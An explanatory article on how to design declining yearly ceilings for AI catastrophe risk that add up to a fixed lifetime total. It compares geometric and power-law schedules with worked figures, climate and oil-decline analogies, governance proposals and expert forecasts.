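# Geometric and power-law schedules for declining AI risk ceilings with the same lifetime total

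## Why yearly risk ceilings must add up to a finite total

A declining risk ceiling is a limit on the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe that becomes stricter over time. Catastrophe here means an outcome from which humanity could not recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems. Its annual probability is the chance that it happens in a given year if it has not happened before. An annual ceiling is the highest probability that a society, regulator or developer will accept for that year, and a schedule is the list of ceilings for every year. The lifetime total is the sum of all the ceilings, which is the highest probability of catastrophe that the society, regulator or developer will accept over all time.

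A geometric schedule lowers the yearly risk ceiling by the same percentage every year, while a power-law schedule lowers it quickly at first and then ever more slowly. Both can start from the same ceiling, say 0.1%, and add up to the same lifetime total, say 1%. It is less obvious why ceilings should fall at all, since regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft mostly set a low limit and keep it.

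### The trouble with a constant ceiling

A constant ceiling of 0.1% a year uses up a lifetime total of 1% in ten years. Lowering the ceiling only delays this, to a century at 1 in 10,000 a year and to 10,000 years at 1 in a million. In general, a constant ceiling *c* above zero uses up a total *L* after *L*/*c* years, and the ceiling must then be zero to stay within the total. If risk instead stays at *c*, the chance of getting through *n* years without catastrophe is (1 − *c*)ⁿ, which approaches zero as *n* grows.

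In *The Precipice* (2020), a book on existential risks, which threaten to destroy humanity's long-term potential, the philosopher Toby Ord applies this arithmetic to humanity's whole future. Ord rejects zero risk as "an impossible target" and thinks that attempts to reach it could backfire. He also rejects a low, steady level of risk. If humanity brought existential risk down to 1% per century and held it there, it would last another 100 centuries on average, only about 5% of the time it has already survived. Ord concludes that each century must carry less risk than the one before, and that humanity needs "a strict risk budget over our entire future", a non-renewable resource that it shares among future generations.

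A lifetime risk budget limits total risk only if it is non-renewable, meaning that the risk run in earlier years still counts against it. People who have survived a 1% risk might feel entitled to a new budget, since the past risk can no longer hurt anyone. But if survivors renew a 1% budget every ten years, they are back to a constant 0.1% a year, which makes catastrophe almost certain eventually.

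Ord's numerical example starts with a risk of 1% in the first century and cuts it by a tenth each century after that: 1%, 0.9%, 0.81% and so on without end. These risks add up to 10%, because the schedule is equivalent to starting with a budget of 10% and using a tenth of what remains each century. The first century uses 1% and leaves 9%, the second uses 0.9% and leaves 8.1%, and the budget never runs out. Ord calculates that on this path humanity has a 90.46% chance of never suffering an existential catastrophe.

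Ord writes about all existential risks together and counts in centuries. His reasoning also applies to a yearly budget for AI risk alone, though his numbers don't, and that budget would be one part of any overall budget. Risk can rise for a while, as long as the whole series of ceilings still adds up to the chosen total. Ord is fairly hopeful that people could keep cutting risk for so long, but that is a separate question.

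### Adding ceilings and multiplying survival chances

The risks in Ord's example sum to 10%, but the chance of catastrophe is 9.54% because a catastrophe can happen only once. Of 10,000 possible futures, 1%, or 100, end in catastrophe in the first century. The second century's 0.9% risk applies only to the remaining 9,900, so about 89 of those end in catastrophe, while simple addition would count 90. The exact chance is one minus the product of the chances of surviving each period, 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 and so on. Adding the risks overstates the chance of catastrophe whenever more than one period carries risk.

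Adding up risks overstates the probability of catastrophe, and the gap grows with the size of the risks. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of limits on AI development, uses the hazard rate, which is the chance per month that catastrophe strikes if it has not struck yet. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, but the probability of catastrophe within the year is about 11%. In the model's scenario for development at full speed, the probability of catastrophe is 75%, but the summed hazard is about 1.39, or 139%.

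Adding the yearly ceilings is accurate enough for dividing up a lifetime total of 1%. If risk sits exactly at the ceiling every year and the ceilings sum to 1%, the true probability of catastrophe lies between 0.995% (1 − *e*^(−0.01)) and 1%, whatever the shape of the schedule. Addition therefore errs on the side of caution by at most 0.005 percentage points, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in any estimate of AI risk.

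### Falling ceilings with no finite sum

Yearly risk ceilings can fall towards zero and still add up to more than any finite total. In the series 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, each term covers half the distance that remains to 2, so the sum approaches 2 and never passes it. Such a series is called convergent. The terms of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … also shrink towards zero, but this series is divergent, because its sum has no upper limit. The pair 1/3 + 1/4 comes to more than 1/2, since 1/3 is more than 1/4. The next four terms, 1/5 to 1/8, also come to more than 1/2, as do the eight after them, and the series contains infinitely many such groups.

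A harmonic schedule has ceilings in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on. The table compares it with two schedules that do have a finite total, each starting from a first-year ceiling of 0.1%. One halves the ceiling every year. The other divides the first ceiling by the square of the year number, giving the proportions 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, and so on.

| Sum of ceilings after | Halving each year | Divided by the year squared | Harmonic |
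|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.200% | 0.155% | 0.293% |
| 100 years | 0.200% | 0.163% | 0.519% |
| 1,000 years | 0.200% | 0.164% | 0.749% |
| 1 million years | 0.200% | 0.164% | 1.439% |
| All time | 0.200% | 0.164% | no limit |

The middle column has a finite total even though its percentage cuts shrink, from 75% in the second year to 56% in the third and about 2% by the hundredth. A constant percentage cut is therefore not the only way to keep a lifetime total finite, so the schedule can be either geometric or power-law.

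Anyone who promises a lifetime total of 1% and publishes harmonic ceilings has made two contradictory commitments, because the ceilings add up to more than 1% by year 12,367. Lowering the first-year ceiling only delays this, because a smaller harmonic series also has an unlimited sum. The contradiction does not imply imminent catastrophe, since even with risk at the ceiling throughout, the chance of survival would not drop to one half for roughly 10^300 years. So long as no single year carries a 100% risk, the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is above zero if and only if the yearly risks have a finite sum.

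### When the danger has an end date

This argument assumes a future without a known end. If the danger lasts for a fixed number of years, a constant yearly ceiling can be set to the lifetime total divided by the number of years. A total of 1% over a century allows 1 in 10,000 a year, and over a billion years it allows 1 in 100 billion a year. A harmonic schedule can also be scaled to fit the total, because its sum over a fixed number of years is finite.

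Some constant figures for AI risk are low enough that the yearly ceiling may not need to decline. *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who starts from an acceptable chance of nuclear meltdown of one in ten million a year and reasons that the acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. Read as yearly ceilings, these would use up a 1% total in one million and ten million years respectively. Someone who expects human history to be shorter than that has no arithmetical reason to ask for a declining schedule. But a body that cannot hold risk below 0.1% this year needs a schedule that declines from that figure to Russell's, and the risk allowed during the decline must also fit within the total.

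The end date can also be much closer. Gan's model keeps a fixed ceiling on monthly hazard because its baseline counts danger only during a "takeoff period" of at most 30 months, which ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The model assumes that the danger then stops, for example because an AI still under control can help to align its successors. If that is right, a budget for all time is unnecessary. But some risk would persist if people kept building and running systems that could escape control, and with any persistent risk the sum has no natural end date and the ceilings have to keep falling.

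Even over a short period, a ceiling on the hazard only loosely limits the total risk. The ceiling in Gan's scenario is a hazard of 0.0492 a month, and thirty months at that level would give a 77% probability of catastrophe. The policy that the paper examines most closely ends at 8%, because its hazard reaches the ceiling only at the last milestone. Both outcomes stay within the ceiling, so only a limit on the summed hazard could rule out the first while allowing the second.

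### Risk limits in AI governance

AI governance in 2026 has few risk figures that anyone could add up to a lifetime total. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that the field most often uses capability thresholds to decide what risk is acceptable. These are levels of performance at which a developer must apply particular safeguards, and they can't be summed because they have no probabilities attached. Many developers also judge "marginal" risk, the extra risk compared with some baseline such as a competitor's model or their own previous one. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines can let absolute risk rise across the industry without anyone noticing, a rise that a lifetime total would reveal.

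*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) considers direct limits on the likelihood and severity of harm more principled than capability thresholds, but finds estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for a decision. It therefore advises companies to use risk thresholds mainly to guide how they set capability thresholds. It also notes that a numerical limit gives companies a motive to produce low estimates. Both worries apply in full to a yearly ceiling of 0.1%, which is only as good as the assessment of whether actual risk stays below it.

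AI companies have made little progress even in stating how much risk they would tolerate. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the published safety policies of twelve AI developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. All twelve scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, often because their policies used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

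Older industries have numerical risk limits. Under US aviation guidance, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) uses yearly figures, which it repeats in the consultation draft of its *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026). For a member of the public, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Papers on AI tend to quote these figures "per plant-year", but they measure the risk to one person, not the chance of an accident at a plant. The limits are also the same every year, which is reasonable for exposure that ends. A person who lives for 80 years at 1 in a million a year accumulates a risk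 of 0.008%, but humanity as a whole has no fixed lifespan.

The closest proposal to a yearly ceiling on AI catastrophe risk is a monthly cap in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals from a forecasting group. It suggests that outside assessors estimate the existential risk each leading company creates and that the government cap it, for example at 1% per company per month. The group calls this level "enormously high". The three companies it assumes would, at that cap, use up a lifetime total of 1% in about ten days. The cap could rise or fall as evidence comes in, particularly evidence about what China does.

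Other proposals use some of the same terms. The Future of Life Institute proposes that national authorities approve assessments showing that the risk of major harm from certain powerful systems is below authorized levels. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit* call for interim thresholds with iterative updates. *CENTRY* (2026), a statistical method for monitoring AI systems, uses the term "risk budget", but it divides the budget among datasets, hardware and models rather than over time. A limited search in December 2026 found no regulator, developer or research group that had proposed a ceiling on the risk of AI catastrophe that falls from year to year on a fixed schedule, though one may exist.

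## Fitting both schedules to the same total

A geometric schedule has two parameters, the first ceiling and the percentage by which the ceiling falls each year. A power-law schedule has three: the first ceiling, an exponent, and a constant, measured in years, that controls how soon the fall slows down. Fixing the lifetime total removes one free choice from each schedule. In the worked example, a lifetime total of 1% and a first-year ceiling of 0.1% fully determine the geometric schedule, but the power-law schedule still needs an exponent.

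### The geometric schedule

Let *B* be the lifetime total and *c* the yearly reduction, so that each ceiling is 1 − *c* times the one before. If the first ceiling is *r*₁, the ceilings are *r*₁, *r*₁(1 − *c*), *r*₁(1 − *c*)² and so on, and their sum is *r*₁/*c*. Setting this sum equal to *B* gives

*r*₁ = *cB*

So the first year's share of the total equals the yearly percentage reduction. A first ceiling of 0.1% is a tenth of the 1% total, so the ceiling must fall by 10% every year. If it fell by 8% a year, the ceilings would add up to 1.25%, and if it fell by 12%, to only 0.83%, leaving part of the budget unused.

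It may be easier to choose a halving time *h*, the number of years the ceiling takes to fall by half. Then (1 − *c*)^*h* = 1/2, so *c* = 1 − 2^(−1/*h*).

| Halving time | Yearly reduction, and first year's share of the total | First ceiling for a total of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 50% | 0.500% |
| 2 years | 29.3% | 0.293% |
| 5 years | 12.9% | 0.129% |
| 10 years | 6.7% | 0.067% |
| 20 years | 3.4% | 0.034% |

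The worked example cuts the ceiling by 10% a year, which halves it every 6.6 years. For the same total, a slower decline has to start from a lower ceiling. If a regulator wants the ceiling to halve every 20 years, the first ceiling can be no higher than 0.034%, about a third of the example's. That schedule is useless if nobody can get risk that low in the first year.

Climate scientists use the same rule for carbon. They have found that global warming is roughly proportional to cumulative carbon dioxide emissions, so any temperature limit implies a quota that all future emissions must share. Raupach, Davis and colleagues (2014), in *Sharing a quota on cumulative carbon emissions*, divide the quota by current yearly emissions to get an "emission time" *T*, the number of years the quota would last at the current rate. If emissions began to fall exponentially at once, they would have to fall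 at a rate of 1/*T* a year. (Where emissions are still growing, the eventual rate is typically more than twice that.)

A risk budget's years of cover, the equivalent of emission time, are the number of years the remaining budget would last if risk stayed at the coming year's ceiling. The worked example starts with ten years of cover, so its ceiling must fall by one tenth a year.

The required cut rises steeply as cover runs short. Raupach, Harman and Canadell (2011), in *Global climate goals for temperature, concentrations, emissions and cumulative emissions*, put the cover for an even chance of staying below 2°C at 47 years in 2010. By the 1/*T* rule, that means a decline of about 2% a year. For 1.5°C, Global Carbon Budget's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* reports 150 billion tonnes left and emissions of 43.3 billion tonnes in 2026, which gives about three and a half years of cover.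 If emissions stayed the same next year and then fell geometrically, they would have to fall by 29% a year. An AI regulator would be in a similar position if it adopted a 1% total when actual risk was already 0.3% a year.

### The power-law schedule

The usual way to write a power-law decline is as a smooth curve,

*r*(*t*) = *r*₀(1 + *t*/*τ*)^(−*p*)

Here *t* is the number of years since the schedule began, *r*₀ is the risk allowed per year at the start, *p* is the exponent and *τ* is the constant. While *t* is small compared with *τ*, the bracket is close to 1 and the allowed risk stays near *r*₀. Once *t* is much larger than *τ*, the allowed risk falls roughly in proportion to *t*^(−*p*).

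The area under this curve is the lifetime total. It is finite only if *p* is greater than 1, and then it equals

*B* = *r*₀*τ*/(*p* − 1)

To fit the schedule, a regulator chooses the total *B*, the starting rate *r*₀ and the exponent *p*, then solves for the constant *τ* = (*p* − 1)*B*/*r*₀. With a total of 1%, a starting rate of 0.1% a year and an exponent of 2, *τ* is ten years. The budget remaining after *t* years is *B*(1 + *t*/*τ*)^(−(*p* − 1)), which is also a power law, with an exponent one lower than the ceiling's.

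Petroleum engineers have long fitted this family of curves to the falling output of wells. *Application of Decline Curve Analysis To Estimate Recovery Factors* (Jahediesfanjani, 2017), a US Geological Survey chapter, gives their version as *q* = *q*ᵢ(1 + *bD*ᵢ*t*)^(−1/*b*), where *q* is the production rate, *q*ᵢ is its initial value, *D*ᵢ is the initial speed of decline, and *b* sets the curvature. This is the same formula with *p* = 1/*b* and *τ* = 1/(*bD*ᵢ). Setting *b* to zero gives exponential decline, the smooth form of a geometric schedule, and setting it to 1 gives harmonic decline. Engineers call everything in between "hyperbolic", but in this comparison the term refers only to the schedule with exponent 2, or *b* = 1/2.

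### An exact yearly version

A regulator would publish a list of yearly ceilings, not a curve. For an exponent of 2 there is a list that adds up to the total exactly. The ceiling for year *n* is

*r*ₙ = *Ba*/((*n* + *a* − 1)(*n* + *a*))

where *a* is a constant, called the offset, that plays the part of *τ*. The sum is easy to find because each ceiling can be written as a difference between two fractions:

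*r*ₙ = *Ba*/(*n* + *a* − 1) − *Ba*/(*n* + *a*)

The second fraction for one year is the first fraction for the next, so they cancel when the ceilings are added, and only the first fraction of the first year and the last fraction of the last year survive. Mathematicians say that such a sum telescopes. The first fraction of year 1 is *Ba*/*a*, which is simply *B*. After *n* years the ceilings therefore add up to *B* − *Ba*/(*a* + *n*), and the remaining budget is

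*Ba*/(*a* + *n*)

This keeps shrinking towards zero but never reaches it, so the ceilings use up the whole total over all time and never exceed it.

In year 1 the formula gives *r*₁ = *B*/(*a* + 1), so a first ceiling of a tenth of the total needs *a* = 9. The remaining budget is then 9/10 of the total after one year, 9/11 after two, 9/12 after three and 9/18, or half, after nine.

The offset is 9 in the yearly version, while the smooth curve has a constant of ten years, because the two versions use the 0.1% figure differently. On the smooth curve, 0.1% is the rate at the opening instant, and it starts to fall immediately, so the first year uses only 0.091%. In the yearly version, 0.1% is the ceiling for the whole first year. The gap between the versions stays small. After 50 years, the smooth curve leaves 16.7% of the total unused and the yearly version leaves 15.3%. For the geometric schedule,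 the figures are 0.7% and 0.5% respectively.

The same method works for other exponents, although the formula for the ceilings is less neat. The regulator sets the remaining budget after *n* years to *B*(1 + *n*/*τ*)^(−(*p* − 1)), and each year's ceiling is the amount by which the remaining budget falls during that year. The first year uses a share *s* of the total if *τ* = 1/((1 − *s*)^(−1/(*p* − 1)) − 1). With *s* = 0.1, *τ* is 9 for an exponent of 2, as before, and about 18.5 for an exponent of 3.

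Research on AI systems that modify themselves already uses the hyperbolic formula. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework in which a system adopts a change only if a statistical test shows an improvement. The framework allows a probability of at most *δ* that the system ever adopts a change that is not an improvement. It can divide this budget by giving test number *k* an error probability of *δ*/(*k*(*k* + 1)), which is the hyperbolic schedule with an offset of 1. In a run with a budget of 5%, the first test had an error probability of 2.5% and the second 0.83%, leaving a third of the budget for any later tests.

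### The schedules as spending rules

Under both schedules, each year's ceiling can be written as a share of the remaining budget. In the worked example, the geometric schedule's ceiling is always a tenth of what remains. The hyperbolic schedule's ceiling is a tenth in the first year, an eleventh in the second, a twelfth in the third, and in general 1/(*n* + *a*) in year *n*.

Both rules allow 0.1% in the first year, leaving 0.9%. In the second year, the geometric rule allows a tenth of that, or 0.09%, and the hyperbolic rule allows an eleventh, or 0.082%. This small difference grows because the hyperbolic rule allows only a twentieth of what remains in year 11 and a hundredth in year 91.

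Years of cover are the number of years the remaining budget would last at the current annual ceiling. The geometric schedule always has ten years of cover, while the hyperbolic schedule starts with ten and gains one every year. A regulator can apply the geometric rule knowing only how much of the budget remains, but to apply the hyperbolic rule it must also know how long the schedule has been running.

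Ord's example, in which humanity uses a tenth of its remaining risk budget each century, is the geometric rule with a total of 10%. Oil fields in exponential decline follow the same rule. Their production rate is a fixed share of the oil left to produce, so it falls in a straight line as the total already produced rises. Jahediesfanjani fits such a line to one phase of the Sable oil field in Texas. The line starts at 2,950 barrels a day and falls by about 300 barrels a day for every million barrels produced, so it reaches zero at 9.85 million barrels. The geologist uses the observed decline to estimate an unknown total, while the regulator chooses the total first and calculates the decline from it.

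### What to match besides the total

Two schedules with the same lifetime total can still start at very different levels, so comparing them requires matching them in a second respect. The choice of what to match affects which schedule looks stricter.

If both schedules start with a ceiling of 0.1%, the hyperbolic schedule has lower ceilings in the early years. It takes nine years to reach half of the lifetime total, while the geometric schedule takes 6.6.

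Suppose instead that both schedules must have spent half of the total after 6.6 years. A hyperbolic schedule reaches that point after a number of years equal to its offset, so *a* is now 6.6 and the first ceiling is *B*/7.6, or 0.132%. This is almost a third higher than the geometric schedule's first ceiling. Matching the schedules at a later date raises the hyperbolic schedule's first ceiling further. The geometric schedule has spent 90% of the total after about 22 years, and to match that, the hyperbolic schedule needs an offset of only 2.4 and a first ceiling of 0.29%.

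An advocate of either schedule could therefore make it look like the cautious one by choosing what to match. Equal first ceilings seem the fairest basis for AI risk, because a regulator can compare the first ceiling with current risk and current safety measures, but can't do the same with a half-spent date decades away. But a power law is "tighter early" only when the first ceilings are equal, so it would be wrong to present this as a general property of power laws.

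Leaving out the offset makes the ceilings proportional to 1/*n*², which fixes the first year's share at 6/π², or 61% of the total. For a total of 1%, the first ceiling is 0.61%, and all later ceilings add up to 0.39%. Wu and colleagues used this allocation in the original version of their framework. It may suit a sequence of tests in which the first is the most important, but a society that has just begun to regulate AI would use most of its risk budget in the first year.

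Without an offset, the exponent alone determines the first year's share of the total. For that share to be a tenth, the exponent would have to be about 1.11, and 62% of the total would then fall after the first 50 years. The offset lets a regulator choose the starting level and the exponent separately.

### What the exponent does

The table uses the smooth curves. Each starts at 0.1% a year and has a lifetime total of 1%, and only the exponent differs.

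| Exponent *p* | Constant *τ* | Years to spend half of the total | Unspent after 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 year | 1,023 | 67% |
| 1.5 | 5 years | 15 | 30% |
| 2 | 10 years | 10 | 17% |
| 3 | 20 years | 8.3 | 8% |
| Exponential limit | – | 6.9 | 0.7% |

As the exponent rises, the power law converges to exponential decline. A low exponent leaves more of the budget for later generations, but only by sharply cutting the early allowance. With an exponent of 1.1, the permitted risk has to fall by more than half in the first year.

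Tian and Ramdas (2019) study this choice for a different kind of budget in *Online control of the familywise error rate*. They consider researchers who test an endless stream of hypotheses and want to keep the probability of even one false discovery below a fixed level. The simplest method gives each test a share of that level. The shares add up to one and can be proportional to 1/*i*^*q* for test number *i*, where *q* is greater than 1. In a simplified model where real effects have a constant frequency and strength, they prove that if testing never stops, researchers find more real effects the closer *q* is to 1. If testing stops after a fixed number of tests, a very slow decline reserves some of the budget for tests that never happen, so the best *q* is higher, though it moves towards 1 as the number of tests grows.

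The proof offers only limited guidance on AI risk. A longer future is a reason to reserve more of the risk budget for later, and so to choose a lower exponent. But a society that leaves some of its risk budget unused is just safer than it planned to be, whereas a researcher with unused error budget has missed discoveries. Identifying a best exponent would require knowing how much early AI development is worth, which the proof doesn't address.

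A power law with an exponent of exactly 1 has an infinite total, but the total is finite for some schedules that decline more slowly than any power law with a higher exponent. Tian and Ramdas also use shares proportional to 1/((*i* + 1)log^*q*(*i* + 1)), again with *q* greater than 1, and the logarithmic factor keeps the sum finite.

### Harmonic ceilings by mistake

On the hyperbolic schedule in the worked example, the remaining budget falls in proportion to 1/(*n* + 9). It is easy to give that shape to the ceilings by mistake. The result is a harmonic schedule:

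*r*ₙ = 0.1% × 10/(*n* + 9)

The harmonic schedule with an offset starts at 0.1%, and its next two ceilings are 0.091% and 0.083%, close to the geometric schedule's 0.09% and 0.081%. But its ceilings add up to more than 1% in year 17, more than 2% in year 61 and more than 3% in year 182. The harmonic schedule without an offset, which also starts at 0.1%, takes over 12,000 years to pass 1% because its ceiling halves in the second year. The offset makes the early cuts gentler, so the overrun happens within the working lives of the people who set the schedule.

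The formulas for gas wells show why no choice of constants can fix this. *Predicting Gas Well Performance with Decline Curve Analysis* (2025) gives cumulative production under both kinds of decline. For the engineers' hyperbolic curves, it is *q*ᵢ/((1 − *b*)*D*ᵢ) multiplied by a term that never exceeds 1, so the total has an upper limit. For harmonic decline, it is (*q*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ/*q*), which keeps growing as the rate *q* falls. In the example, *q*ᵢ/*D*ᵢ is 1%, so the total risk society has accepted rises by another percentage point each time the permitted risk falls by a factor of about 2.7.

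Shale gas forecasters have run into the same problem. Wang (2017), in *What Factors Control Shale Gas Production and Production Decline Trend*, explains that fits to shale wells often give values of *b* above 1, which correspond to exponents below 1 and imply an infinite amount of gas. Curves with very different values of *b* look alike early in a well's life and diverge only in the long term. The first few ceilings on a risk schedule reveal just as little about the lifetime total. A gas forecaster gets new data every month, but a regulator has to check the formula itself.

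When a fitted curve has no finite total, forecasters have to switch to another curve. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), in *Production Decline Curve Analysis in the Annual Energy Outlook* (2023), switched from hyperbolic to exponential decline once a well's output was falling by only 10% a year, and counted production over 30 years in total. A regulator could fix a harmonic schedule in a similar way, but the decline after the switch has to be steep enough. After ten years, the harmonic ceilings above add up to 0.72% and are falling by about 5% a year. If they kept falling at a constant 5% from year 11, the lifetime total would be 1.72%. To stay within 1%, the regulator would have to treat the remaining 0.28% as a new geometric budget. The planned ceiling for year 11 is 0.05%, which gives 5.6 years of cover, so each later ceiling would have to be 17.8% lower than the one before.

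It is safer for a regulator to set the remaining budget first and derive the ceilings from it. If the remaining budget starts at 1% and falls towards zero, and each year's ceiling equals that year's decrease, the ceilings cannot add up to more than 1%, whatever the shape of the curve.

Harmonic ceilings are usable if the schedule has an end date. For a known maximum of *K* tests, Wu and colleagues give test *k* an error probability of *δ*/(*kH*), where *H* is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*. Scaling the harmonic schedule above in this way would keep its total over a century to 1%, but would lower its first ceiling from 0.1% to 0.041%. If the danger lasted longer than a century, none of the 1% would be left for the later years.

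## How much risk each schedule allows in early and late years

In the worked example, a lifetime total of 1% and a first-year ceiling of 0.1% determine every later ceiling in both schedules. The geometric ceiling falls by a tenth each year. The hyperbolic ceiling, with its offset of 9, is 9%/((*n* + 8)(*n* + 9)) in year *n*.

### Yearly ceilings

| Year | Geometric ceiling | Hyperbolic ceiling |
|---|---|---|
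| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.09% | 0.0818% |
| 5 | 0.0656% | 0.0495% |
| 10 | 0.0387% | 0.0263% |
| 24 | 0.00886% | 0.00852% |
| 25 | 0.00798% | 0.00802% |
| 50 | 0.00057% | 0.0026% |
| 100 | 0.000003% | 0.00076% |

The hyperbolic schedule allows less risk than the geometric schedule in each of years 2 to 24, and about a third less in years 10 and 11. From year 25 on it allows more, because a power law has a long tail. Its ceiling is 4.6 times the geometric one in year 50 and about 260 times in year 100.

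Two different schedules that add up to the same 1% must cross at some point, so a schedule that allows more risk late must allow less at some earlier time. Since the first ceilings are also equal here, the hyperbolic schedule must offset its higher late ceilings by allowing less risk than the geometric schedule in the years just after the first.

The crossover takes 24 years because the hyperbolic schedule's larger remaining budget has to make up for the smaller share it allows each year. The geometric schedule always allows a tenth of its remaining budget, while the hyperbolic schedule allows a shrinking share and so uses its budget more slowly. At the start of year 25, the geometric schedule has 0.080% left and allows a tenth of it, while the hyperbolic schedule has 0.273% left and allows one thirty-fourth of it. The hyperbolic schedule's remaining budget is 3.42 times as large, but the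 geometric schedule's share is only 3.4 times as large, so the hyperbolic ceiling is slightly higher.

For the smooth versions of the schedules, let *x* be the time since the start divided by the initial years of cover. The exponential curve has then fallen to *e*^(−*x*) of its starting level and the hyperbolic curve to 1/(1 + *x*)². These are equal again when *x* = 2 ln(1 + *x*), which gives *x* ≈ 2.5. The crossover therefore comes at about 25 years with ten years of cover, and would come at about 50 with twenty. Changing the lifetime total doesn't move the crossover if the first ceiling changes in proportion.

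The exponent of a power-law schedule has only a small effect on when its ceiling begins to exceed the geometric one. If both schedules have the same total and first ceiling, this happens in year 23 with an exponent of 3 and in year 29 with an exponent of 1.5.

### Cumulative risk

The next table shows how much of the lifetime total each schedule has spent if risk sits exactly at the ceiling every year.

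| After | Geometric | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 41% | 36% |
| 10 years | 65% | 53% |
| 20 years | 88% | 69% |
| 24 years | 92% | 73% |
| 50 years | 99.5% | 85% |
| 100 years | 99.997% | 92% |

The gap in cumulative risk is widest after year 24, the last year in which the geometric ceiling is higher. By then the geometric schedule has allowed 0.92% and the hyperbolic schedule 0.73%. The difference is 0.19 percentage points, or about 19 more catastrophes in 10,000 possible futures. The widest gap would be 0.11 points with an exponent of 3 and 0.31 points with an exponent of 1.5.

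From year 25 on, the hyperbolic schedule has the higher ceiling every year, so the gap between the two running totals slowly closes. It is still 0.15 points after 50 years and 0.08 after a century. The hyperbolic schedule's running total stays below the geometric schedule's at every date after the first year, and the two become equal only in the limit of infinite time.

These results assume that both schedules start with the same ceiling. If they instead reach half of the total on the same date, the early comparison reverses. The hyperbolic schedule then has the higher ceiling in years 1 and 2, the lower ceiling in years 3 to 28, and the higher ceiling again from year 29. Its running total is higher for the first six years, with the largest gap, 0.043 points, after year 2.

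Matching the 90% dates instead makes the reversal much larger. The hyperbolic schedule's running total is then higher than the geometric schedule's at the end of each of the first 21 years.

### How long the tails last

| Share of the total spent | Geometric | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7 years | 9 years |
| 90% | 22 years | 81 years |
| 95% | 29 years | 171 years |
| 99% | 44 years | 891 years |
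| 99.9% | 66 years | 8,991 years |

The remaining risk budget shrinks to a tenth of its size every 22 years on the geometric schedule, while on the hyperbolic schedule each tenfold reduction takes about ten times as long as the one before. A hyperbolic schedule that began in 1136 would reach 99% of its lifetime total at the end of 2026.

A schedule with a long tail allows more risk to later generations. The geometric schedule allows a combined risk of about 1 in 3.8 million for everyone who lives after its first century, while the hyperbolic schedule allows about 1 in 1,200, which is thousands of times as much. That is still only 8% of the lifetime total, and people in the first 25 years bear 74% of it, compared with 93% on the geometric schedule, but the later generations did not choose the total.

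The higher risk that the hyperbolic schedule allows in late years can also help the people living then. Suppose engineers can never get the risk from AI below one in a million a year. The geometric ceiling drops below that level in year 67, after which society could comply only by giving up the systems that create the risk. The hyperbolic ceiling drops below it in year 292. If the minimum risk never falls, both schedules eventually force society to give up those systems, but the hyperbolic one allows 225 more years to find a way to remove the risk.

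A schedule that allows little risk in later years still has to be enforced in those years. Both schedules set a ceiling for every future year, and the geometric one soon becomes far stricter. After year 44 it allows only 0.01% for all later years combined, so a single year at 0.1% would use ten times the remaining allowance. A regulator that stopped enforcing the ceiling in year 45 would need good reason to think that the danger had ended or that others would contain it.

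The geometric schedule requires institutions to bring risk close to zero within a few decades and keep it there, while the hyperbolic schedule requires them to keep making small reductions for centuries. In year 111, the geometric ceiling falls below Stuart Russell's upper figure of one in 100 million per year. The hyperbolic ceiling does so in year 2,992. To follow the hyperbolic schedule that far, governments would have to preserve the formula, the starting date and a method of measuring risk that gives comparable results for nearly three thousand years.

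### What forecasters expect

Forecasts give some idea of how far these ceilings are from the risk people expect. The most useful ones have dates, because a probability without a date cannot be converted into a yearly rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which AI experts gave a 0.3% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

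The ceilings limit the risk of an outcome from which humanity could never recover, but *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, defines a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. That definition includes disasters whose survivors might well rebuild, but not a permanent loss of human control that killed few people. The forecasts could therefore be too high or too low as estimates of the risk that the schedules limit.

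If each date means the end of that year, the experts' figures imply a risk of about 0.07% a year until 2030, 0.09% from 2031 to 2050 and 0.06% from 2051 to 2100. These rates come from median answers to separate questions, so they may not match any single expert's forecast. The expected risk starts below the first ceiling of 0.1% and then stays roughly flat for 74 years while the ceilings fall.

If the schedules began in January 2027, the experts' forecast would stay within both running totals until the end of 2030. The forecast yearly rate would pass the hyperbolic ceiling in 2030 and the geometric ceiling in 2031. By the end of 2050, the hyperbolic schedule would have allowed a total of 0.73% and the geometric schedule 0.92%, while the experts expect 2%. In 2100, the expected rate would be about 47 times the hyperbolic ceiling and more than 1,300 times the geometric ceiling.

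The institute has also begun to collect forecasts from AI models. According to its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), each model searches the web, reads sources and submits probabilities with a short rationale every week. The headline figure is the median probability that four leading models give for an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population and has AI as its immediate cause. On September 10, 2026, it was well above the experts' figures for 2050 and 2100.

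The table compares both groups' forecasts with the schedules. The last column shows when the 1% total would run out, counting from the forecast date and assuming the risk is spread evenly within each period. The slow-progress and rapid-progress scenarios come from the expert survey.

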